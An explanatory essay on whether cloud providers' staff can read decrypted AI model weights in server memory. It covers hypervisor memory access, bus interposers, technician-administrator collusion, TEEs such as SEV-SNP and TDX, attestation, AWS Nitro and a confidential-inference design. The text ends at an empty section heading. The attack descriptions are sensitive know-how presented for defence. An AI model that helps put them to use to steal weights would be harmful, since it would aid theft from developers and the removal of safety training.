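# Protecting data in cloud server memory from a provider's own operators

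## Where decrypted data sits in a server and who can touch it

Cloud computing customers rent servers in the data centres of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and run their programs there over a network. The provider is the company that owns or runs the servers. An operator is anyone who acts for the provider, from the technician who replaces broken parts to the executive who can order a room unlocked. Contracts and ordinary care make this arrangement tolerable for most data. It is harder to accept when the data is very valuable and a thief needs only one copy.

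The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, are the clearest case. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training. While a model is in service, its weights have to be in a data centre, which often belongs to someone other than the developer.

People disagree about whether the provider's staff can read decrypted data when they have physical access to the server, meaning that they can touch, open, rewire or remove it. Some think the provider's own rules and supervision are enough to keep staff out. Others rely on processors that encrypt their memory and issue signed proof of the software they run. A third group holds that anyone who can open the server can read the data in it.

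### Why a server has to decrypt

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is stored on a disk, data in transit, which is crossing a network, and data in use, which is being processed. Ordinary encryption protects the first two well because nobody needs to read a file while it is stored or sent, so the key can be kept elsewhere until the file arrives.

A server must decrypt data before computing on it, because a good cipher turns numbers into bits that look random and destroys every useful relation between them. If you encrypt 3 and 5 and multiply the results, the product has nothing to do with 15. For as long as the server works on the data, a readable copy exists somewhere inside it. Attempts to protect this copy are usually called confidential computing, the term used in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one chip maker's protections.

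Fully homomorphic encryption is the only real exception. Its ciphers keep enough algebraic structure for a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an answer that only the client can decrypt. It has recently become much faster. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, February 2026) reports just under 100 seconds on a GPU for each token (a word or piece of a word) from Llama-3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 30 November 2026) announced a public preview, from the company Belfort, of a system that runs the similar Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 chips. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a speed of 1.7 tokens per second for one user at a time, with at most 513 tokens for the prompt and answer combined.

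For model weights, a bigger problem than speed is that these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public information and states that it does not protect them. *FAME* (2025) considers an owner who uploads an encrypted model to a cloud, but notes that most work on speeding up homomorphic encryption assumes an unencrypted model. Encrypting the weights too would mean multiplying two ciphertexts where current systems multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, which takes substantially more computation according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Developers can't yet use homomorphic encryption to keep a large model's weights from their cloud provider.

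### From the disk to the arithmetic units

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example of how a model's weights move through a server. Meta publishes the weights, so they aren't secret, but their size is easy to calculate. Eight billion numbers at two bytes each make a 16-gigabyte file. The leading companies' models are far larger and occupy many chips at once, but they take much the same path.

The file starts on a drive, either in the server or in a separate storage system, and is normally encrypted there. Someone who steals the drive gets 16 gigabytes of data they can't read without the key. In common schemes the key is no more than 32 bytes long, and the software that decrypts the file has to hold it in memory while it works. An attacker can therefore copy the encrypted file, read the key from a running machine later, and decrypt the weights without having to capture them in decrypted form.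 If the provider's own key service keeps the key between loadings, disk encryption protects the file less well against the provider than against thieves.

The file travels from storage across the data centre's network to the server's network card, which writes it into main memory. If the customer encrypted the file beforehand, or the customer's software opened an encrypted connection, the cables and the card carry only ciphertext, so someone tapping the fibre can't read the data. Asad and colleagues give TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and LUKS, a disk encryption system for Linux, as examples of software that provides this protection, and they point out that a processor's memory protections don't extend to data that has left memory. Some network cards, however, handle encryption in place of the processor, so the readable data is in the card. The very fast links that join accelerators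 in different servers also often run unencrypted for speed.

The processor decrypts the file in main memory, which consists of DRAM modules (small removable circuit boards full of memory chips) and the memory bus (the wires that carry data and addresses between the modules and the processor). On an ordinary server, everything in the modules and on the bus is unencrypted, and someone can get at it in two quite different ways.

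One way to reach decrypted data is through the server's software. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks like a separate computer to its customer. By default, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory, as well as its registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the data it is working on. It can also pause a virtual machine, save a snapshot of it, or move it to another server. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could pause a customer's machine, copy its whole memory to a file and resume it, and the customer might notice a brief interruption.

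The other way is by hand. The modules come out of their sockets without much trouble, and an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a module and its socket, can record or alter the traffic on the bus. (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr (2025), in *Memory Under Siege*, also list cold-boot attacks, which recover what lingers in the chips after the power goes, and direct-memory-access attacks, which go in through a peripheral.)

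The decrypted weights may spend only seconds or minutes in main memory before moving elsewhere. This offers limited protection, because anyone who controls the software can restart the program that serves the model, which sends the whole file through main memory again.

Next the weights go to the accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. In most servers they travel over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its plug-in devices, and by default they are not encrypted. The link passes through connectors, and often through extension boards or cables, so someone who can open the server has places to insert a recorder. Engineers already buy such recorders to find faults in new hardware. Recording is difficult because the link is so fast. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the bandwidth of a current sixteen-lane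 link as 63 gigabytes per second, enough to transfer the example file in about a quarter of a second. But an operator who controls the server's settings can usually make the link run slower.

The model's weights stay in the accelerator's own memory for as long as the model is in service. On large data-centre chips, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM inside the same package as the accelerator. As with main memory, the contents are readable by default, and the driver software on the host can copy them out. Physical extraction is harder than from main memory because the wires run inside the package, so there is no module to pull and no socket to fit an interposer into. Someone can remove the whole accelerator, but the contents fade once it loses power. When engineers split a large model across many accelerators, each one holds only part of the weights.

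To produce one token for one user, the chip normally has to read every weight of a model like Llama 3.1 8B from that memory. Nvidia's H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to You and colleagues, so it can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights about 200 times per second. This limits unencrypted speed for a single user on one H100 to roughly 200 tokens per second, far above Belfort's 1.7 tokens per second on eight newer chips. For security, this means the accelerator can't keep the weights locked away and fetch them only occasionally, because it needs all of them continuously while the model is answering.

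At the end of the path, the numbers pass through small memories on the chip into the arithmetic units, where circuits multiply them by the user's data. They must be unencrypted at this point unless the system uses homomorphic encryption. An administrator could read some of them with a debugger, but would have little reason to, because the same numbers are in accelerator memory. Someone who opened the server still couldn't reach these signals without laboratory work to open the chip package and probe structures far thinner than a hair.

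### Memory encryption, trusted execution and attestation

Chip makers have gone after the exposed stretch in the middle of this path with three techniques, which they usually sell together.

With memory encryption, a circuit at the edge of the processor encrypts data as it leaves for the DRAM modules and decrypts it when it returns, using a key that stays inside the chip. Someone who pulls out a module or listens on the bus gets ciphertext, while the processor still computes on decrypted data. Encryption alone does not provide integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the data, or freshness, the assurance that nobody has replaced it with an old copy. Many designs also use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so a listener can tell when a value recurs at an address without being able to read it.

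A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the processor's operation that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine's software. A TEE that covers a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still decides when that machine runs and how much memory it gets, and can switch it off at any time, but the hardware blocks attempts to read its memory and registers. Customers therefore don't have to trust the provider's system software. They still have to trust the chip maker and their own code, because a TEE doesn't protect a program that leaks its secrets through a bug. Since the work inside is ordinary computation, a TEE slows it down far less than homomorphic encryption would. *EnclaveX* (2026) served Llama 3.1 8B from a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, using Nvidia's standard serving software, and measured some extra delay before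 the first token compared with an unprotected machine.

Attestation is meant to let a remote customer check that isolation is switched on. When the confidential machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a description of the hardware, using a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer set in the chip. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights file from the disk into protected memory. The fingerprint establishes what Asad and colleagues call "identity, not behavior", so the chip will sign an accurate fingerprint even if the software contains a back door.

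### Four kinds of operator

Security specialists often rank attackers by skill and money. The research organisation RAND does this for AI systems with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. In Thiergart's summary, these range from amateurs at SL1, through cybercrime syndicates and insiders at about SL3, to states attacking their priority targets at SL5. For a provider's own staff, access matters at least as much as skill, and it helps to distinguish four cases.

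The first is a technician who has brief physical access to the machine but no password. The technician has a few minutes, perhaps an hour, at an open rack and a good reason to be there, such as a failed drive or a memory module that keeps reporting errors. On an ordinary server, this access yields limited data because the drive holds ciphertext and DRAM loses its contents soon after it loses power. Leaving a recording device behind would work better, but someone then has to retrieve the recordings, which may take a second visit.

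An administrator with software control, by contrast, has full control of the hypervisor but cannot open the server's case, and may work in another country. On an ordinary server, this administrator can still copy the memory of every virtual machine. TEEs exist mainly to stop this operator. Even against a TEE, the administrator keeps some useful powers, such as choosing which physical server a customer's virtual machine runs on.

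If the technician and the administrator work together, the administrator can move the target onto the server the technician has prepared, restart it so that the weights load again, and slow the hardware down while the recorder runs. The administrator may also be able to file the repair request that gives the technician a reason to be at that rack. Rules that make it hard for one person to hold both kinds of access are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the two people don't know or trust each other.

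The last case is a team with executive backing, which can remove a server from the building, record it as scrap, and keep it running for weeks in a workshop with laboratory instruments. The team can also falsify the access logs and get around a two-person rule by choosing both people. It still can't read ciphertext without a key, or sign as the chip maker without extracting the chip maker's key. Unlike the lone technician, it also depends on many people keeping quiet.

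A TEE's threat model lists the attackers and attacks it is designed to withstand. The one that Asad and colleagues describe does not fit these four cases neatly. It treats employees who control the hypervisor and technicians who handle switched-off hardware as potential attackers, but it assumes that whoever hosts the running machine will not carry out invasive attacks such as tapping the memory bus. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the host and the hypervisor's operator are typically the same company, so the customer is supposed to distrust that company in one role and trust it in the other. This is reasonable when the attacker is a lone administrator. But when the attacker is a backed team, the same people fill both roles, and the customer can rely only on the provider's word and whatever controls it keeps over its own staff.

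## The case that a provider's own controls keep its staff out

The large cloud providers have spent years taking powers away from their own administrators, and they let nobody near a server without a reason on file. People who think these controls are enough argue that an administrator can't read a customer's memory because the machine has no command that does it. They add that a technician who can touch the machine doesn't know whose data is on it, works on camera, and has to pass a metal detector at the door. In their view, any group large enough to get around both obstacles would have to include senior people at a company that depends on its customers' trust, and those people would be risking the company and their own freedom for one theft.

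Even designers who work with protected processors rely on some of the provider's controls. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes the same assumption about the host as Asad and colleagues, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) says that confidential virtual machines depend on "operators who do not tamper with nodes and enforce strong access policies". So a customer who rejects the provider's controls altogether can't fall back on a TEE, at least as these designers use it.

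### A server with no administrator login

The usual example is the Nitro System, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched in 2017 and now uses under all the modern servers it rents out through its EC2 service.

On a conventional server, the hypervisor comes with a lot of system software for networking, storage and management, and an administrator can log in to it. AWS moved those jobs off the main processors onto separate small computers on plug-in cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the cards, a security chip and a very small hypervisor work together, and the order in which they start explains most of the design.

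When the server powers up, the security chip holds the main processors in reset. The main card, the Nitro Controller, starts first and checks its own firmware (the low-level software built into a device). If the firmware has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server goes out of service. If it hasn't, the controller checks the firmware on the main board, releases the processors, and loads a signed copy of the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive. An engineer who wanted to install a hypervisor that copies memory would have to get it through AWS's signing process.

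The hypervisor has no shell (the prompt at which an administrator types commands), no network software, no general file system and no device drivers. It accepts commands only from the controller. The controller accepts a fixed set of commands from AWS's management network, and it authenticates and logs each one. AWS says that none of these commands gives an operator of any rank access to customer data. Under AWS's *Passive communications design*, the parts also don't open connections themselves. They wait for a command, act on it and return a result.

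When AWS engineers can't diagnose a rare fault with the permitted commands, they can't look inside the production machine. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS probably wouldn't accept this inconvenience if its engineers had another way to get into the machine.

In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of the hypervisor on its Graviton5 processors that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this code keeps each virtual machine's data private while the machine starts, runs and shuts down (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The machine-checked proof is 330,000 lines long (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). It assumes correct hardware and covers only what software can read, so it does not cover a recorder attached to the wires.

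AWS makes the same promise for AI hardware. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism for reaching data that customers send to an accelerator, whether one of AWS's own Trainium chips or a GPU. AWS also sells Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a customer's virtual machine. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as any other Nitro machine, and its extra isolation is meant to keep out the customer's own staff. The threat model in Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) accordingly starts with an attacker who controls the customer's side.

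Nitro looks like a strong defence against an administrator who controls the software but has no physical access to the server. If AWS built what it describes, nobody at AWS can copy a virtual machine's memory using software alone.

### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to assess seven claims about its Nitro System. Five are that AWS staff cannot log in to a host (the physical server), read customer content through an administrative command, access content on encrypted drives, access encrypted network traffic, or put their own code on a host. The other two are that every administrative command requires authorisation and that every one is logged. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of NCC Group's report, conclude that the design fully supports all seven.

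The reviewers reached this conclusion by interviewing several of Nitro's most senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and by reading internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not review in depth how AWS had built any component, and they write that they can't vouch for whether the implementation matches the design. They excluded the hypervisor's code, the cards and their firmware, the physical environment and the physical security controls. They also treated the question of how the start-up checks would withstand an attacker with physical access as either out of scope or a matter for other work.

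The review is still useful because weeks of questioning would probably have revealed a hidden maintenance login. Redford and Kuan also cover details that a marketing page would omit, such as quotas on how many machines one operator's credentials can affect. They judge that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure, so customers might lose a machine but their secrets wouldn't be exposed. They also report that the design forbids operators from moving a customer's data to another machine. This would remove one method of attack for an administrator working with a technician, though AWS's wider control software still launches virtual machines, and NCC Group did not assess that software in general.

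People use NCC Group's report to support a much broader claim than its review covered. AWS (2023) says the report confirms that Nitro has "no mechanism for anyone at AWS to access your data on Nitro hosts", and commenters have cited it in online arguments over whether a cloud company's executives could steal model weights. But "anyone at AWS" includes a technician with a recorder on the memory bus, and NCC Group did not examine what such a technician could do.

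AWS's documents treat physical attacks on memory as a separate problem from operator access. After describing the ban on operator access, *Confidential computing* describes memory encryption as an additional defence against "physical attacks at the memory interface level", and AWS now encrypts main memory by default on its newer processors. Wilson's talk credits the Nitro security chip with protection against physical attacks, but the functions AWS lists for the chip are guarding stored firmware, guarding some slow management connections and controlling the processors' reset pins. These help against someone trying to plant altered firmware, but the list doesn't include protecting the fast wires between the processor and its memory modules.

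AWS evidently doesn't regard Nitro hardware as equally safe in every location. It rents out Outposts, which are racks of Nitro hardware installed in the customer's own building. The AWS service terms exclude Outposts from any commitment that depends on AWS's physical security, and AWS's design documents describe an extra hardware key that protects the controller's drive in these racks.

### Guards, cameras and divided jobs

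So it falls to the building to stop the technician. Microsoft describes its data centres in enough detail to follow one through a shift.

A technician entering a Microsoft datacenter needs an approved request, which covers only certain areas for a limited time. After passing the fence and the guards, the technician must complete two-factor authentication that includes a biometric check. At the entrance to the server floor, guards carry out a full-body metal scan and admit only approved devices. Cameras record the front and back of every rack, and Microsoft normally keeps the video for at least 90 days. Guards scan the technician again on the way out, and there is a last checkpoint at the building exit. Microsoft reviews every quarter who still needs access.

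Google and AWS also restrict physical access to their data centers. Google uses laser-based intrusion detection, though it keeps some servers in buildings that belong to other companies. Most Google employees never visit a data center, as the title of Wong's *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (2020) indicates. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, AWS staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data center floor, and they lose access as soon as they have no business need for it, even if they stay with the company.

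All three companies also try to keep the people who can physically reach a server from knowing whose data it holds. Microsoft forbids anyone inside a data centre to log in to the systems that run Microsoft 365, its office software service. It also assigns the building's power and cooling to one team and server repairs to another. AWS's *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data* describes background checks and a division of duties, and AWS compares its physical and software monitoring records when it sees a need. A repair ticket only has to give a rack position and the part that failed, so a technician looking for one company's data among thousands of similar machines wouldn't know which server to open.

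A provider's staff may not know which servers hold a particular customer's data, but this protects AI models less than it seems to. A leading developer's model runs in racks that look nothing like ordinary servers, and the developer may rent a whole hall or site, so everyone who works there will know whose model it runs.

The rules for old hardware are strict but mostly concern stored data. AWS keeps every storage device in the data centre until staff have destroyed it or wiped it by the methods in NIST 800-88, a US government guideline. Google tracks equipment by bar code, overwrites retired drives with zeros and physically destroys any that it can't erase. These measures stop a technician from selling discarded drives but do little against a recorder that someone has added to a working server.

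Google also has controls against insiders who are already at the rack. It removes or disables spare ports and, "in certain scenarios", puts racks in locked enclosures with alarms (Google, 2024). If the enclosure alarm and the sensor on a server's case go off together, the affected programs can shut down and wipe their data while the network cuts off the rack. Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine can't extract any data.

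A provider's controls may well stop someone who breaks into a running server, but it is harder to believe they would stop someone with a repair ticket. Fitting an interposer, a passive recorder that sits under a memory module, normally means switching the server off. Wiping the memory at that point doesn't hinder the attacker, because the interposer records data after the server is back in service. Google checks the identity of some devices before it lets them operate, but a passive recorder has no identity to check. Metal scans would probably catch an interposer in a pocket, but they would be less useful against one in a box of spare memory modules, which a repair technician has every reason to carry.

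A team with executive backing faces even fewer obstacles. The alarms go to the provider's own security office, and the provider's own software controls what gets wiped. Someone senior enough can log the whole visit as planned maintenance.

### What auditors test

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers themselves, so they get auditors' reports instead. AWS doesn't offer customers tours of its data centers, saying that visitors would get physically close to other customers' machines, and its service terms require customers to waive any right of physical access to its servers.

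The two best-known security audits are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet published criteria. In the more demanding version, called Type II, the auditors also check that the controls worked over a period of months, usually by sampling. For example, they might pick names from the door log and look for the matching approvals. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its auditors check that an organisation has assessed its risks, chosen controls for them and followed its own procedures.

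Microsoft publishes the names of the eight data-centre controls that its SOC 2 audit covers. Five cover granting access, verifying security, reviewing who has access, entry mechanisms and cameras. Two cover maintenance and environmental systems such as cooling, and one covers incident response. AWS says outside auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements a year, and that on site they may interview staff about drive disposal, watch camera feeds and examine the electronic locks.

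These audits are useful evidence that the guards and locks exist and that the company doesn't ignore its own rules. An auditor can report that everyone on the floor in March had an approved request, but that doesn't show whether one of them left something inside a server. Neither standard is meant for buildings that hold government secrets, and neither requires the auditor to open a running machine and try to read its memory. Auditors also work largely from tickets, logs and recordings that the company supplies. They can catch carelessness and perhaps a dishonest employee acting alone. But accountants have long accepted that controls of this kind can fail when employees collude or management overrides them, which is what a customer would most want to rule out.

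### What a provider would lose by stealing

Perhaps the controls don't need to withstand the company's leaders, because the leaders have strong reasons to leave them in place. Redford and Kuan argue similarly that AWS employees have no reason to see customers' data and that letting them see it would go against the company's business goals, so the people who build and run Nitro have an interest in keeping themselves out.

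A theft would carry severe penalties for the provider and the staff involved. AWS has promised in its service terms since 2023 that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on Nitro machines, so a theft would break the contract as well as the law. In the United States, an individual who steals trade secrets faces up to ten years in prison. The provider would lose far more than that one customer's business, since banks and government departments would have to ask whether their own data was safe. Any technician, administrator or guard who took part could also report the theft to the police and ask for leniency.

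For most data this seems convincing. No sensible cloud company would wreck its business to read a retailer's sales records.

The argument is weaker for model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so each could gain from seeing a competitor's, although they have also invested heavily in some of the developers they host, which gives them a reason to protect those developers' weights. The operation can also be short, since one successful recording is enough. Fear of getting caught may be less of a deterrent too, because a passive recorder on the memory bus may leave nothing that the customer can see, and the door records and video belong to the provider.

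Deterrence is least effective against people who don't bear the provider's losses. A technician who takes a bribe from a foreign intelligence service, or gives in to its threats, isn't thinking about Amazon's reputation. A government that orders a provider to cooperate can also ensure that nobody goes to prison for it.

### Staff who did abuse their access

The best-known public cases of insider abuse come from consumer services, where employees used software they had been given for their jobs. In 2010, after the website Gawker reported that a Google engineer had looked into teenagers' accounts, Google confirmed that it had dismissed him for breaking its privacy rules. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with collecting information on users for Saudi Arabia. One had already left the country, and a jury convicted the other in 2022. A design like Nitro's is meant to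 prevent this kind of abuse by not giving anyone such a tool.

A search at Microsoft in 2012 is closer to the case of a team with executive backing. While looking for an employee who had leaked Windows code, the company searched the Hotmail account of a blogger who had received some of it. Its own lawyers approved the search, and there was no court order. The search became public in 2014 through court filings. Microsoft said its terms of service allowed the search, but after some days of criticism it promised to pass such cases to the police in future. The rules that kept ordinary employees out of customers' mail did not stop the company that had written them. This is weak evidence about theft, because Microsoft thought it was acting lawfully and had much less at stake than a company stealing a rival's model would.

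Entry records can be wrong if one employee scans another's badge. When US prosecutors indicted a Google engineer in 2024 for stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres, they alleged that a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. A biometric check at a server hall would make this harder, but it would not stop a colleague from helping in some other way.

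None of these people opened a server, and there appears to be no public case in which a cloud provider's employee used hardware to read a customer's live memory. If many technicians could easily commit this crime, at least one would probably have been arrested by now, so the lack of cases is reassuring about ordinary staff. It is less reassuring about a small, well-prepared group, because victims might never notice the theft, a provider that found a recorder in one of its own servers would be tempted to deal with it quietly, and model weights have been worth this much effort for only a few years.

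## The case for encrypting memory and checking the machine remotely

A customer who relies on a provider's own controls has to take the provider's or an auditor's word that they work. Supporters of confidential computing would rather rely on attestation, a signed statement from the chip inside the server. Asad and colleagues complain that background checks and access audits don't change the machine itself, so its hypervisor can still read everything.

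Amazon's Nitro System changes the machine, but customers still depend on AWS to design it, sign its software and tell them what is running. With a confidential virtual machine, a chip maker that doesn't run the data centre vouches for what is running. The two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

### How AMD's chips keep the hypervisor out

AMD developed SEV-SNP in stages. In 2016 it gave each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, but the hypervisor could still read the virtual machine's registers whenever it paused. In 2017 AMD encrypted the registers too. A hostile hypervisor could still tamper with memory it couldn't read, for example by restoring an old copy. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP introduced the current design to prevent this.

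The keys come from the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When the provider launches a confidential virtual machine, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it, so two customers who start identical software get different keys. It then loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that handles traffic between the chip and the DRAM modules. No software on the main cores can read the key from the Secure Processor or the memory controller.

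From then on, encryption is automatic. Every memory request carries a number that identifies the virtual machine, and the controller uses the matching key. If the hypervisor reads the same memory, the controller doesn't apply the customer's key, so the hypervisor gets ciphertext.

The controller also mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses and an attacker can't usefully copy ciphertext from one place to another. The encryption is still deterministic, so ciphertext at a single address repeats whenever the data does. Researchers have used these repeats to work out what a virtual machine was doing, by having the hypervisor repeatedly read the machine's ciphertext. AMD's newer chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. It works inside the memory controller, so it doesn't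 hide ciphertext on the wires outside it.

The hypervisor still decides where in DRAM each virtual machine's memory goes, because it has to divide the server among them. To stop it from abusing this power, SEV-SNP keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory. A server with a terabyte of memory needs about four gigabytes for the table. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and at which of that machine's addresses the page belongs. The processor checks the table when a virtual machine uses its private memory and when the hypervisor tries to write to a page.

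Suppose a virtual machine has stored data at its address A, and a malicious administrator wants it to read different data there. The administrator can have the hypervisor assign a new page to the machine and redirect address A to that page. But the hardware marks every newly assigned page as not yet accepted, and only the virtual machine can accept one. The next time the machine reads address A, the processor raises an exception. Because the machine has already accepted a page for that address, the exception shows that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and the machine should shut down.

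Asad and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that a virtual machine either reads back what it last wrote or gets an exception. That seems right for attacks by software. But the table records who owns each page and holds no checksum of the page's contents, so none of these checks would detect someone changing the data in a DRAM module or on the wires leading to it.

### How Intel does it

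Intel has the same aim but uses a program, called the TDX module, where AMD uses a separate processor. Intel signs the module, which runs in a special mode of the main processor, from a range of memory that no other software can access. The hypervisor has to call the module to create, run or delete a protected virtual machine. When the virtual machine pauses, the module saves its registers in encrypted memory and wipes them before the hypervisor regains control of the processor.

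Like AMD's processors, Intel's generate a fresh key for each protected machine. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the module also keeps a table of pages so that no page can belong to two protected machines at once. One extra bit on each 64-byte line of memory marks the line as protected. A hypervisor that tries to read such a line gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext.

Some Intel processors also have an optional mode that checks memory for changes. The memory controller uses a secret key to compute a 28-bit code from each line, and stores the code in space otherwise used to help correct memory errors. When it reads the line back, it recomputes the code and compares the two. Someone who alters a line without the key has about one chance in 268 million of matching the code. But an attacker who restores an old line along with its old code will pass the check, because that code is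 valid for that line.

Both designs have had serious bugs. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft, published by Intel, found three flaws that let an attacker break TDX's central security guarantee, either by forging attestation data or by taking over the whole module. Google reviewed version 1.5 of the module, which had grown by 34,862 lines of code, and found more vulnerabilities, all of which Intel says it has fixed. On the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys.

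Chip makers can patch most such bugs, and a customer can refuse to use a machine that lacks the patch. These measures don't help with the stolen AMD secret. Asad and colleagues explain that someone who has the secret can forge a report for any firmware version on the affected chip, including one that fixes the flaw.

### Checking the machine before sending the key

None of this protects a customer who can't tell whether it is switched on. A dishonest provider could run the customer's virtual machine on an ordinary server and say it was confidential.

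Attestation starts while the provider is assembling the virtual machine. On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor takes each page of the starting software and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the page's contents, its address and the hash of everything loaded so far. If anyone changes a single byte or loads the pages in a different order, the final hash will be different. In a typical set-up, the hash covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. It doesn't cover programs that the machine loads from disk later, so the starting software has to check those.

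Once the virtual machine is running, it can request a report of about one kilobyte from the Secure Processor. The report contains the final hash, the firmware versions, the chip's identity, whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip and the firmware versions. A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new signing key, which the old firmware can't compute.

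These parts protect against a dishonest administrator. Suppose a developer has put its encrypted weights in the provider's storage and kept the key on its own computers. The administrator could start the developer's virtual machine with an extra program that copies the weights out, but then the hash would be wrong. Turning on debugging would show up in the report. The administrator might also send a report saved from an earlier, honest launch, so the developer sends a new random number each time, which the virtual machine has to include in its 64 bytes.

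An administrator could instead start the right software, let it get a genuine report, and intercept the weights key when the developer sends it. To prevent this, the virtual machine first creates a public and private key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the 64 bytes along with the random number. If they don't both fit, it can hash them together. The developer encrypts the weights key with that public key. The administrator can intercept the message but can't decrypt it, because the private key never leaves protected memory.

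On TDX, the module collects the fingerprints, and a small protected program on the same server signs them. The customer then makes much the same checks.

The developer also has to follow the chain of certificates back to the chip maker's root certificate. It should already have a copy of the root, because someone who controls the network could send a fake one. It should also reject certificates that the maker has revoked and firmware with known flaws. It has to know the right hash in advance, which means building its software so that the bytes are exactly the same every time, because even a different timestamp inside one file would change the hash.

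If everything matches, the developer sends the key, and the weights become readable only inside the protected machine. The report describes how that machine started, so it won't show whether an attacker broke into its software later.

### A design for serving model weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies these techniques to a deployed AI model. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. They assume that the model's owner, the user who sends it prompts, and the service provider may each try to steal from the other two, and that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the hypervisor, the network and the storage.

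The owner encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one held in a key management service. The service uses keys on request without releasing them. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. On the server, a loader program starts inside the TEE and copies in the encrypted weights. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the encrypted key and an attestation report containing a new public key. The service checks the report, decrypts the weights key, re-encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.

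The loader contains no secrets of its own, so the owner, the provider and the users can read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each party also be able to build the loader and compare the result with the version in use, because whoever builds it could insert a back door.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to run the key service, and the choice matters a great deal if the threat is the provider's own staff. The provider's ready-made service is the most convenient. But anyone who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can edit the rules and grant themselves the key, and the provider has both network and physical access to the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that this defeats the purpose. A developer who pays for confidential servers but leaves the key with the provider gives the provider a way around them.

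The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine elsewhere. This keeps the provider out, but the owner then has the difficult job of building a secure key service and getting all the attestation checks right. The last option is to run the service inside the TEE, so the key never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5, its two highest security levels, as effectively requiring this. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

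The design depends on several promises from the provider. The hardware has to isolate the TEE from the hypervisor and measure the TEE's software correctly, and the keys that sign the attestation reports must not have leaked. The protection also has to cover the accelerator, where most of the model's computation runs. A provider can also promise to limit its operators' access, as AWS does with Nitro. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have trouble checking such limits. They cite NCC Group's report as having verified Nitro's limits, but NCC Group assessed only Nitro's design.

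Many of the listed risks are mistakes the system's builders could make. They might leave debugging on, write loose rules for the key service, or let an attacker into the computers where they build the loader. They might also find a flaw in an old loader but forget to withdraw its access to the key, and an attacker could then start that loader and exploit the flaw.

Other risks come with the parts that the builders buy, including flaws in the processor or accelerator, hardware tampered with before delivery, and stolen signing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also put physical attacks, such as cold-boot attacks, in this group. For the whole group, they advise watching for newly published vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly, which doesn't help if the manufacturer doesn't intend to issue a patch. They also report that RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protections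 against physical attack.

### Which physical attacks encryption stops

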